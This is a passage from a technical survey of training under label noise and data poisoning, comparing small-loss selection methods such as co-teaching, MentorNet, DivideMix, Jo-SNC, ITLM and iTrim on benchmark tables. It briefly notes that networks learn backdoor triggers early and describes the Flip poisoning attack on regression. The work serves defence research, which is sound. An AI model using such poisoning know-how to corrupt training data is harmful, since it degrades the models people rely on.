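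The proof requires d to be at least a constant times n², with additional logarithmic factors. In so many dimensions, the random parts of different examples are almost at right angles, so memorizing one example hardly affects the others. Real datasets have far fewer dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, but each image contains only 3,072 numbers. Even without the constant and the logarithms, 3,072 dimensions would be enough for only about 55 images.

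The two stages also appear where the theorem does not apply. Han and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, which is below n² = 10,000, and saw the signal dominate first and memorization later. They also trained a deeper network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%. The theorem does not give an exact threshold for real data or the time at which to apply it. Han and colleagues suggest stopping when validation accuracy peaks.

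### When the order breaks down

**A network may not fit correct labels first when a wrong label is the most common one in a class.** The correct label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. In one test by Gui and colleagues, 81% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, so 19% of the images in each class had the correct label and 9% had each wrong one. Ordinary training still reached 44.9% accuracy at its best epoch. But when they gave 50% or 60% of a class's images the label of a single other class, some mislabeled images had lower losses than correctly labeled ones.

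**Errors follow the content of the image.** Suppose only 10% of trucks are labeled "automobile", but 80% of blurred trucks are. A network can learn "blurred trucks are automobiles" as a pattern, and the correctly labeled blurred trucks then look like the mistakes. If blurred trucks formed their own cluster, these errors would violate the condition set by Li and colleagues, which limits the share of wrong labels in every cluster. Gui and Han's theorems exclude such errors.

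Human labeling mistakes are often of this kind. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) calculated how much weight training gives each CIFAR-10 image. They used a loss equal to one minus the probability of the label, which puts the most weight on half-learned examples and almost none on those whose labels get a probability near zero. With random errors, correctly labeled images received on average 3.2 to 3.6 times as much weight as mislabeled ones. The ratio was only 1.3 with mistakes by human annotators and 1.0 with systematic errors. With ordinary cross-entropy, mislabeled images received more weight than correctly labeled ones under all three kinds of error.

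**Training lasts too long.** The table shows the test accuracy of ordinary training in Gui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and at the last epoch.

| Type of error | Wrong labels (ε) | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| Random | 45% | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| Random | 81% | 44.9% | 19.5% |
| Every class to the next one | 40% | 83.2% | 56.1% |
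| Five classes to similar ones | 20% | 86.6% | 75.8% |

With 45% random label errors, continuing to the last epoch lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A more robust loss function delays the fitting of wrong labels but does not prevent it. Ou and Zhang trained on handwritten digits with the loss described above, which has a theoretical guarantee against random label errors, and the network still fitted the wrong labels after enough epochs. Changing only the learning rate made ordinary cross-entropy much more resistant to wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data.

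**The network is already trained.** The proofs by Li and Han assume that training starts from random weights. A pretrained network has features that distinguish many individual images, so it may need only a few epochs to fit the correct labels and then the wrong ones, which would leave little time when their losses differ. The same features could also help the network fit correct labels first, by giving images of the same class more similar representations and so strengthening their combined effect on the weights. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the data, and experiments with networks trained from scratch cannot settle it. If the pretraining data already contained the mislabeled examples, their losses could be low from the first step.

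Even when networks fit correct labels before incorrect ones on average, that order reflects how common a pattern is rather than whether its label is correct. Networks also learn rare but correctly labeled examples late, and they can learn a backdoor early if many poisoned examples share the same trigger.

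## Co-teaching and other small-loss selection methods

Neural networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so for part of training a low loss suggests a correct label. Small-loss selection therefore chooses examples while the network is still learning and ignores those with the highest losses. It usually does this separately for each mini-batch, the small random group of examples used for one gradient step.

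### The flaw in self-selection

The simplest version uses a single network. Self-paced learning, which dates from 2010, trains only on examples whose loss is at most a threshold λ. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, describe it with an objective that is essentially

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{v\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

For a fixed model, the best choice is vᵢ = 1 if example i's loss is below λ and vᵢ = 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, the objective adds λ for every discarded example, like the variant of least trimmed squares that Meng and colleagues solve exactly. Self-paced learning therefore trims examples by a loss threshold instead of discarding a fixed number.

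Early selection mistakes can reinforce themselves because each selection changes the losses used for the next one. A large network can fit individual images, so training on a mislabeled image lowers that image's loss and makes the method likely to select it again. A correctly labeled image that the method leaves out does not have its loss lowered in this way.

### How co-teaching works

Co-teaching interrupts this feedback by using two networks that select examples for each other. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, give the networks f and g the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each mini-batch of 128 images, the algorithm does the following:

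1. Compute the loss of every image under f and select the share 1 − β with the lowest losses.
2. Do the same under g, which usually gives a slightly different selection.
3. Update f with a gradient step on the images selected by g's losses.
4. Update g with a gradient step on the images selected by f's losses.

The discarded share β grows during the first epochs. In epoch T it is

$$\beta_T=\tau\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\Big),$$

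so the kept share falls from about 1 to 1 − τ and then stays there. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 epochs and τ to the true error rate ε, which they assumed to be known. With ε = 45%, the algorithm keeps 77.5% of each batch in the fifth epoch and 55%, or about 70 images, from the tenth epoch to the last, the 200th.

Discarding little at the start is safe because the networks have not yet memorized any wrong labels, and sensible because an almost untrained network's losses are a poor guide to which labels are correct. The exact schedule for increasing the discarded share seems to matter little. Han and colleagues tried nine schedules on handwritten digits with 45% systematic errors. The fastest reached the full discarded share in the third epoch, and the slowest had not quite reached it by the end of training. Eight schedules gave between 87.3% and 88.4% accuracy. The other gave 75.6%, but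 faster and slower schedules both did well, so this result does not suggest a trend.

The exchange does not reduce the number of wrong labels in any one update. If f mistakenly selects 10% of the mislabeled images because their losses are low, g trains on all of them. This training does not directly lower the images' losses under f, so f's mistake does not immediately reinforce itself. The images return to f only if their losses under g also become low. Han and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

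### Results on artificial label errors

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of three image collections: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 photographs but in 100 classes. Their "symmetric" noise consists of random errors. Their "pair-flip" noise consists of systematic errors that give a share of each class the label of the next class. The table compares co-teaching with four alternatives:

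- ordinary training on all the data;
- F-correction, which estimates how often each class gets each wrong label and adjusts the predictions accordingly;
- Decoupling, which trains two networks only on examples where their predictions differ;
- self-paced selection with one network.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary | F-correction | Decoupling | Self-paced | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
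| MNIST | 45% systematic | 56.5% | 0.2% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST | 50% random | 66.1% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 20% random | 94.1% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% systematic | 49.5% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% random | 48.9% | 59.8% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% random | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% systematic | 32.0% | 1.6% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
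| CIFAR-100 | 50% random | 25.2% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% random | 47.6% | 61.9% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Co-teaching was the most accurate method in all six cases with 45% or 50% wrong labels. With 20% random errors, F-correction was better on all three datasets. F-correction failed under heavy systematic errors, where its accuracy of 0.2% was far below the 10% that guessing would give, probably because its estimates confused the correct class with the neighboring one.

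On CIFAR-100 with systematic label errors, co-teaching gained only 2.8 percentage points over ordinary training. Each of the 100 classes has only 500 training images, and 225 of those carry the same wrong label, so the networks have little time to learn the correct pattern before they learn the wrong one.

These figures are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, which puts ordinary training at a disadvantage because the network has memorized many wrong labels by then. Gui and colleagues' results for the best and last epochs suggest that someone with a clean validation set could get part of co-teaching's benefit by stopping early.

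### Other ways to choose the examples

**MentorNet** replaces the fixed threshold with a small second network that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the example's loss, the difference between this loss and a running average of recent losses, the label, and how far training has progressed. In the main version, it learns the weights from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose correct labels are known.

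Jiang and colleagues redrew 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, which made about 36% of all labels wrong. A large network reached 69% accuracy with ordinary training, 85% with self-paced selection and 89% with MentorNet. They then applied the weighting rule learned on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the accuracies were 45%, 55% and 68%, respectively. A much smaller network gained only three points on each dataset. For MentorNet, Han and colleagues tested self-paced selection without trusted labels, so their comparison does not show whether co-teaching is better than the learned version.

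**Decoupling** addresses the growing influence of wrong labels late in training. In *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) decide when to update based on disagreement between two networks instead of on the label. As the networks improve, they disagree less often, so updates become rarer.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that this procedure makes a limited number of updates when the networks are simple linear classifiers and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 for ε = 40%. The result does not guarantee any level of accuracy. They also prove that, for some data, the final error can be at least 1/8 even if every label is correct, because two randomly chosen starting classifiers may stop disagreeing too early.

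Disagreement between the networks does not identify wrong labels. If errors are random, they are as common where the networks disagree as anywhere else. Han and colleagues found that the examples Decoupling selected had no larger share of correct labels than the whole dataset.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced **Co-teaching+** in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* They observed that co-teaching's two networks become more and more alike, until each is effectively selecting its own data again. Their method first keeps the examples in a batch on which the networks disagree, then applies co-teaching's exchange of small-loss examples to those. On a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes with 50% random errors, it reached 41.2% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for co-teaching. With 45% systematic errors, it reached 26.5%, slightly below co-teaching's 27.4%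 and slightly above the 26.1% from ordinary training.

**JoCoR** does the opposite and pulls the networks together. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, compute one joint loss for each example and update both networks on the examples where it is lowest. The joint loss is a weighted sum of the two networks' ordinary losses and a term that measures how much their predicted probabilities p and q differ:

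$$D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_{c}(p_c-q_c)\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The term is zero if the predictions are identical. With two classes, predictions of 90% and 60% for the same class give 0.54. According to *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (2022), the method assumes that two networks will agree on most correctly labeled examples and are unlikely to agree on mislabeled ones. This assumption is more plausible for random errors than for systematic ones, from which both networks can learn the same wrong answer.

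*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps all the training images and discards only the labels that are probably wrong. It trains two networks and fits a statistical mixture model to each network's losses on all the training examples, then uses the model to split the data into a probably correct part and a probably wrong part. Each network trains with the split produced from the other's losses, using the original labels for the probably correct part and guessed labels for the rest.

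Guessing new labels for suspect examples instead of discarding them keeps more data, which matters most when many labels are wrong. It also creates a new way for errors to reinforce themselves, called confirmation bias, because a wrong guess becomes a training label. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey, reports that later researchers found this bias in DivideMix, even though its two networks exchange their splits of the data to avoid it.

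### Do two networks help because they differ?

Yu and colleagues consider lasting disagreement between the networks essential, while JoCoR deliberately reduces it. Both papers report better results than co-teaching on standard benchmarks, so good results don't require lasting disagreement.

Comparing co-teaching with self-paced selection gives a rough idea of what the second network adds. On CIFAR-10 with systematic errors, co-teaching was 14.5 points more accurate. With random errors, its lead was 0.6 to 2.9 points across all three datasets. This pattern fits the feedback argument. Systematic errors give many images the same wrong label, so a network that starts to learn that label will select more and more of the mislabeled images. Self-selection does less harm with random errors because they are spread over different wrong labels.

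Cleaner selection does not explain all of co-teaching's lead in accuracy. On MNIST with random label errors, about the same share of each method's selected examples had correct labels, yet co-teaching was still slightly more accurate. Han and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' different abilities.

The second network also made little difference when the wrong images belonged to none of the classes. Yu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures from other datasets and kept the original labels. Accuracy was 79.3% to 79.7% with self-paced selection, 79.4% to 80.1% with co-teaching, and 79.3% to 80.6% with co-teaching+, depending on the source of the pictures.

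Some reported gains may come from averaging, because the average prediction of two networks is usually more accurate than either network's own. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, trained networks on ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels. A single network reached 79.4% accuracy. Two networks that finished ordinary training and then continued with co-teaching reached 82.2% with their predictions combined. The comparison does not include the combined accuracy of two networks without co-teaching, so it does not show how much of the 2.8-point gain came from selection. Continued training at a lower learning rate may also have contributed.

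The case for exchanging selections is therefore strongest when errors are frequent and systematic. In the other comparisons, the gains are small enough that averaging or differences in training could account for much of them.

### Retraining from scratch in each round

Iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM) needs only one network at a time because it restarts from random weights in each round, which limits how much selection mistakes reinforce themselves. The selection still depends on the previous network's mistakes.

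For CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi ran four rounds of training with early stopping, then four rounds of full training. They set the kept fraction 5 percentage points below the true share of correct labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | ITLM | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% systematic | 86.63% | 90.00% | 91.74% |
| 20% systematic | 80.17% | 89.34% | 91.33% |
| 30% systematic | 73.47% | 87.08% | 90.72% |
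| 40% systematic | 62.03% | 81.01% | 90.14% |
| 30% random | 73.60% | 88.23% | 90.72% |
| 50% random | 64.74% | 82.51% | 89.26% |
| 70% random | 49.58% | 64.74% | 85.78% |

ITLM recovered 79% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels when 30% of the labels had systematic errors, but only 42% when 70% had random errors. With the random errors, too, a perfect selection would have helped much more, since the 30% of labels that were correct were enough for 85.8% accuracy.

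Shen and Sanghavi also compared ITLM with MentorNet's published results at 40% random errors. ITLM reached 86.1%, MentorNet with a predefined weighting rule reached 77.6%, and MentorNet with a rule learned from 5,000 trusted labels reached 88.7%. MentorNet used a stronger network, which reached 96% on the original CIFAR-10, while ITLM's reached 92.4%. Compared with those accuracies, ITLM lost about 6 points, the predefined rule 18 and the learned rule 7. By this measure, ITLM did about as well as the learned rule without any trusted labels, but it had to train a network eight times.

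### Selecting within batches or over the whole dataset

ITLM and DivideMix compare losses across the whole training set, whereas co-teaching, co-teaching+ and JoCoR discard a fixed share of every mini-batch. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that the share of wrong labels varies between batches, so discarding a fixed share removes correct labels from batches with few wrong ones and keeps wrong labels in batches with many.

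If batches are random and 20% of all labels are wrong, a batch of 128 contains 25.6 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Even if every wrong label had a higher loss than every correct one, discarding the 26 highest-loss examples from each batch would leave about 2% of the kept labels wrong, because some batches contain more than 26 wrong labels. At an error rate of 45%, with the number discarded raised to match, this rises to about 3%. Variation between batches is therefore a modest problem at this batch size. It gets worse with smaller batches, but poor ranking can do much more damage.

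Ranking the whole dataset avoids the problem but requires an extra pass through the data before each epoch. The method that Sun and colleagues propose, Jo-SNC, avoids this pass by comparing the examples in each batch with a cutoff based on the previous epochs. Instead of the usual loss, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the network gives the label a probability of p, this divergence is

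$$d(p)=1-\tfrac12(1+p)\log_2(1+p)+\tfrac12\,p\log_2 p .$$

It is 0 if p = 1, about 0.31 if p = 0.5, and 1 if p = 0. Cross-entropy, −log p, also depends only on p, so the two measures rank examples in the same order, and every cutoff on one corresponds to a cutoff on the other. (Jo-SNC smooths the labels slightly, so the match is approximate.) Sun and colleagues argue that the measure's limited range makes it easier to set a threshold than with cross-entropy, but the limited range is useful mainly because Jo-SNC bases its cutoffs on class averages, which a few very large losses could otherwise distort.

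Jo-SNC also accepts an example if its ten nearest neighbors, the images with the most similar internal features, all have the same label and on average fit that label well. This can prevent a correctly labeled image from being rejected because it is hard for the network to classify.

Sun and colleagues tested several cutoffs on a version of CIFAR-100 that contains both random label errors and images from outside the classes. A cutoff that followed a preset schedule gave 59.9%, one based on the average over all classes gave 60.9%, and separate cutoffs for each class gave 62.7%. All three apply to the whole dataset, so the comparison shows that class-specific cutoffs help but doesn't test whether global selection does.

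Changing the measure used to select examples can matter more than changing the cutoff. On CIFAR-100 with 40% systematic label errors, Sun and colleagues list accuracies of 27.3% for ordinary training, 28.4% for co-teaching and 50.1% for TopoFilter, which keeps the largest connected group of images of each class in the network's feature space. They ran TopoFilter themselves but took most of the other figures from earlier papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

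### Results on real label errors

The table gives test accuracies on image collections with real label errors. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites. The second column is the average accuracy on three sets of web images (aircraft, birds and cars) in which at least 25% of the labels are wrong. Mini-WebVision has about 66,000 images from web searches for 50 classes. The Clothing1M figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the others from Sun and colleagues.

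| Method | Clothing1M | Aircraft, birds, cars | Mini-WebVision | ANIMAL-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.2% | 61.9% | – | 79.4% |
| Decoupling | 68.5% | 75.6% | – | – |
| Co-teaching | 69.2% | 80.4% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| Co-teaching+ | 59.3% | 73.9% | – | – |
| JoCoR | 70.3% | 81.5% | – | – |
| DivideMix | 74.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% | – |
| Jo-SNC | – | 87.1% | 82.6% | 86.2% |

Co-teaching beat ordinary training by only 2.0 points on Clothing1M and 0.8 on ANIMAL-10N, much less than on artificially corrupted data. Co-teaching+ did worse than co-teaching on both datasets where the table lists it, and worse than even ordinary training on Clothing1M. One possible reason is that the examples on which two good networks disagree are mostly ambiguous, so training only on these leaves out the clear ones.

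Co-teaching's 18.5-point gain on aircraft, birds and cars calls for caution. Decoupling gained almost 14 points there without looking for wrong labels, which suggests that the ordinary networks were trained under less favorable settings. On Clothing1M, part of DivideMix's lead may come from balancing the classes. Chen and colleagues list 72.8% for a network with ordinary dropout and balanced classes but no selection, which is better than either co-teaching or JoCoR.

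Figures copied from paper to paper can also be inconsistent. Sun and colleagues list 57.8% for MentorNet when it is trained on mini-WebVision and tested on ImageNet images. Jiang and colleagues originally reported 63.8% for the same 50 classes and type of network, with 58.5% for ordinary training and 57.6% for self-paced selection. Compared with ordinary training, MentorNet is 5.3 points better by the original figure but 0.7 points worse by the copied one.

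Even so, the newer methods are clearly ahead. Jo-SNC beats co-teaching by 19 points on mini-WebVision and by about 6 or 7 on the other two datasets where both were tested. CA2C, a 2025 method that trains two networks in different ways, reached 86.4% on aircraft, birds and cars, close to Jo-SNC's 87.1%. There was less room for improvement on Food101N, a set of about 310,000 food pictures with roughly 20% wrong labels, where ordinary training reached 84.5% and Jo-SNC 88.0%.

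These methods still select examples by how well they fit, but most of them also make use of the rest. Jo-SNC gives several candidate labels to images that probably belong to another class, and it uses images from outside all the classes only to teach the network which classes they don't belong to. Its consistency terms train the network to give similar predictions for altered versions of the same image and for similar images. In one test, ordinary training ended at about 14% accuracy, while training on the selected examples alone gave 56.1%. Using the rejected examples as well raised this to 56.8%, and adding the consistency terms raised it to 62.9%, so most of the improvement beyond selection came from consistency.

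Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, argue that small-loss selection also keeps too few correctly labeled examples when some images belong to none of the known classes. They add a second test that accepts examples whose label gets a high predicted probability. This probability gives much the same information as the loss, so the second test mainly makes the selection less strict. Their method relabels rejected images that seem to belong to a known class and discards the rest.

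### Text and language models

Almost all of this evidence concerns image classifiers. Yu and colleagues also tested one text dataset, which had 11,314 news posts in seven categories. They used label error rates of 20% and 50% for random errors and 45% for systematic errors. Co-teaching+ was the most accurate method in all three cases. With ordinary training, accuracy again reached a high level early and then declined. The network had three layers on top of pretrained word representations, so the experiment shows that small-loss selection can work on text, but not that it helps when fine-tuning a large language model.

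None of the comparisons above involves fine-tuning a language model. Starting with a pretrained network adds complications, and the loss also means something different when the model learns to write answers instead of choosing a class. A question can have many correct answers, and one in unusual words has a high loss, while a fluent but false answer can have a low loss. A convincing test would use fine-tuning data with known errors and compare small-loss selection with discarding the same number of examples at random.

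## How many points to discard, and which clean points are lost

Co-teaching and TRIM both received the true corrupted fraction ε in their original tests. In practice, the discarded fraction β is a guess that may be too low or too high.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 points are poisoned and that these 40 have the highest losses.

| Points discarded | Poisoned points left | Clean points lost | Poisoned share of the kept data |
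|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 140 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Discarding 20 points leaves half of the poison in place. Discarding 140 removes all 40 poisoned points, along with 100 of the 960 clean ones. These 100 are the clean points that the model fits worst, so losing them can do more harm than losing 100 at random, which would rarely matter much. In linear regression with normal noise, trimming 10% of clean data with least trimmed squares (LTS) reduces precision as much as losing 44% at random would. If the badly fitted points have something in common, such as a rare disease, trimming may also remove the model's only information about it.

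### iTrim

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured both errors. They added 4% poison to the three datasets that Jagielski and colleagues had used, then ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error on separate test data was lowest at a guess of 4% and higher on either side. (Like TRIM's own ratio, these percentages count planted points per clean point, so 4% is 3.8% of the combined data.)

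Their method, iTrim, searches for the right guess:

1. Choose a maximum guess and divide the range from zero to that maximum into equal steps.
2. Run TRIM with each guess and record the training loss on the points it keeps.
3. Find the first guess at which the loss is less than a threshold t below the loss at the previous guess.
4. Train on the points that TRIM keeps at that guess.

The loss should fall steeply while TRIM is removing poison and only slightly once it is removing clean points, so a plot of the loss should have a kink near the true poisoned share.

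The table shows when this works for 960 clean points, whose residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 40 poisoned points that all have the same residual. Responses lie between 0 and 1, and for simplicity the model stays fixed at the correct one.

| Points discarded | Mean squared loss, poison residual 0.8 | Mean squared loss, poison residual 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0280 | 0.0026 |
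| 20 | 0.0155 | 0.0023 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| 60 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 80 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |

When the poisoned points have a residual of 0.8, the loss has an obvious kink at 40 discarded points. If their residual is 0.075, about 128 clean points fit worse than the poison, so all the discarded points in the table are clean and the loss falls smoothly. At Müller and colleagues' threshold of t = 0.001, iTrim would stop after discarding 20 points and leave all 40 poisoned points in the data.

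The first case also shows that the rule goes one step too far. The drop from 20 to 40 is large, so iTrim doesn't stop until 60. Even if the data contain no poison, iTrim discards the first step's worth of points. In the main tests, which used six guesses up to 14%, that would be 2.7% of the data.

### How well iTrim worked

Müller and colleagues tested TRIM and iTrim on 26 datasets with seven regression methods (four linear and three nonlinear) and poisoned shares from 0% to 10%. They gave TRIM a fixed guess of 14% for the poisoned share and iTrim the same figure as its maximum. Both defenses reduced the damage, but iTrim did consistently better, especially when the true share was far below 14%, where TRIM discarded the most clean data.

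They also added 2% poison to the warfarin data, which came from 59 contributors. This was slightly more than the average contributor's share. The median error of the seven methods rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by a median of 21%. With iTrim, the median error was 8.51, and the median number of patients within that range was the same as without poison.

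The attack in these tests, Flip, practically guarantees a kink. It copies real points whose responses are near one end of the range and moves each response to the opposite end. Each response therefore changes by at least half the range, which leaves a very large residual under any accurate model. The planted points also have no unusual leverage, because their inputs are copied from real points. Huber regression without any defense had an error of 8.46 on the poisoned warfarin data and 8.40 on the clean data, so trimming was hardly necessary for linear models here.

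Müller and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 26 datasets and report that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well. The upper end of this range is puzzling. When responses lie between 0 and 1, discarding another 2.7% of the data can lower the mean squared error by at most about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 would always stop at the first step.

### What a wrong guess costs

Shen and Sanghavi tested wrong guesses of the share of correct labels on their reduced set of handwritten digits. They set ITLM's kept fraction 5, 10 or 15 percentage points below the true share.

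| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | 5 points too low | 10 points too low | 15 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% systematic | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| 20% systematic | 89.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 30% systematic | 80.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| 40% systematic | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| 10% random | 92.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| 30% random | 91.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
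| 50% random | 88.6% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| 70% random | 80.9% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 68.0% |

Shen and Sanghavi conclude that ITLM is not very sensitive to a wrong kept fraction, especially on cleaner data. The absolute changes are indeed small, about two percentage points when 10% of the labels are wrong. But ordinary training was better than ITLM in four of the eight cases when the kept fraction was 10 points too low, and in six when it was 15 points too low. Excessive trimming is safest when wrong labels do a lot of harm, as with 30% or 40% systematic errors. It did the most damage with 70% random errors, where keeping 15% of the data left only about 450 images.

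Discarding more points does not always make the selection cleaner either. Shen and Sanghavi also trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. When ITLM kept 65% of the images, 97% of those were digits. When it kept 60%, 55% or 50%, only 78% to 84% were digits.

The assumed share of corrupted data matters less in some problems. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) compared methods for estimating an average when 20% of the data were corrupted. Most had nearly the same error whether the assumed share was 1% or 46%, but one did worse when it was too low.

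### Choosing β without knowing ε

For some estimation problems, there is a way to choose β with a guarantee. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, start with any method that has a known error limit f(β) whenever β is at least ε. The limit grows with β. They run the method for a range of values and choose the smallest β whose estimate is compatible with the estimate for every larger value β′, meaning that

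$$\lVert\hat\theta_{\beta}-\hat\theta_{\beta'}\rVert\le f(\beta)+f(\beta').$$

Suppose that f(β) = β and that the estimates for β = 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% are 5.05, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.30. The last two differ by 0.29, but their limits add up to only 0.075, so 2.5% fails. The estimate for 5% is compatible with those for 10% and 20%, so the rule chooses 5%.

If ε is one of the values tried, the resulting error is at most 3f(ε). Each estimate for β ≥ ε is within f(β) of the truth, so these estimates are compatible with each other and the rule never chooses a value above ε. The chosen estimate is then within 2f(ε) of the estimate for β = ε, which is within f(ε) of the truth.

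The limit f usually depends on the amount of ordinary noise, and Jain and colleagues show that no method can give such a guarantee if both the noise level and ε are unknown. Suppose 90% of the measurements are 0 and 10% are 21. The data may be clean, with a true mean of 2.1, or the true value may always be 0 and an attacker may have planted the 21s. Nothing in the data distinguishes rare but real values from corruption. Jain and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to regression.

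### Estimating the noise rate of a labeled dataset

One way to estimate ε in classification is to compare the labels of similar images. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and there are ten classes, two images of the same true class have the same label about 0.8² = 64% of the time, so a match rate of 64% suggests an error rate of 20%. This method overestimates ε when classes are hard to tell apart. If one in ten pairs of similar images comes from two different classes, the match rate falls to about 58%, which suggests an error rate of 24%.

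*XMix* (2026) uses neighbors in this way and calibrates the estimate on CIFAR-10 with simulated errors. The estimate is meant only to place a dataset, or a class within it, in a broad category such as low, moderate, high or extreme noise, which is enough to choose between a few preset selection schedules.

A more detailed approach is to estimate the transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the share of class i that receives label j. The error rate of class i is 1 − Tᵢᵢ. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives error guarantees for such estimates and reports much lower estimation errors than methods that rely on a network's predicted probabilities for single examples. A transition matrix can describe systematic labeling errors, but not those that depend on the individual image.

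### Letting the losses set the cutoff

Another option is to fit two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for a low-loss group and one for a high-loss group. DivideMix does this with normal distributions. If π is the share of the low-loss group, the probability that an example with loss ℓ belongs to it is

$$\frac{\pi\,N(\ell;\mu_1,s_1^2)}{\pi\,N(\ell;\mu_1,s_1^2)+(1-\pi)\,N(\ell;\mu_2,s_2^2)},$$

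where N is the normal density and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group. The method keeps examples for which this probability exceeds a cutoff, such as one half. Suppose the low-loss group contains 70% of the examples, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high-loss group has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A cutoff of one half then discards examples with losses above about 1.1, or 29% of the data, without anyone supplying ε.

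This assumes that one group contains the correctly labeled examples and the other the mislabeled ones. The fit produces two groups even if every label is correct, in which case they may be the easy and the hard examples.

*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) looks for two groups in a different measure. The method draws many random subsets and gives each example the average cross-validation error of the subsets that contain it. A single wrong label barely changes a subset's error rate, so the gap between the groups is small. In an illustration with 1,000 examples, 200 mislabeled, the gap was 0.0015, and separating the groups took two million subsets.

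A single cutoff can also treat classes unequally, because networks are usually less confident about classes with few examples. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, therefore lower the confidence an example needs if its class is small. For a class with nₖ examples, the required confidence is meant to be

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\text{small}}+(\lambda_{\text{large}}-\lambda_{\text{small}})\,\frac{\log n_k-\log n_{\min}}{\log n_{\max}-\log n_{\min}}.$$

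With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, classes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images would need confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. (The formula printed in the paper gives the largest class the limit intended for the smallest, which contradicts the accompanying text.)

Ma and colleagues added this rule to DISC, a method that selects examples by confidence and relabels some of the others. On DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, accuracy over the last five epochs was 45.2% for the original DISC, 57.2% for the modified version, and 46.4% for ordinary training. They also changed two other parts of the training, so the class-wise cutoffs may account for only some of the gain.

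### Validation on contaminated data

People usually choose a setting such as β by trying several values and comparing the results on validation data. But validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same kinds of corruption.

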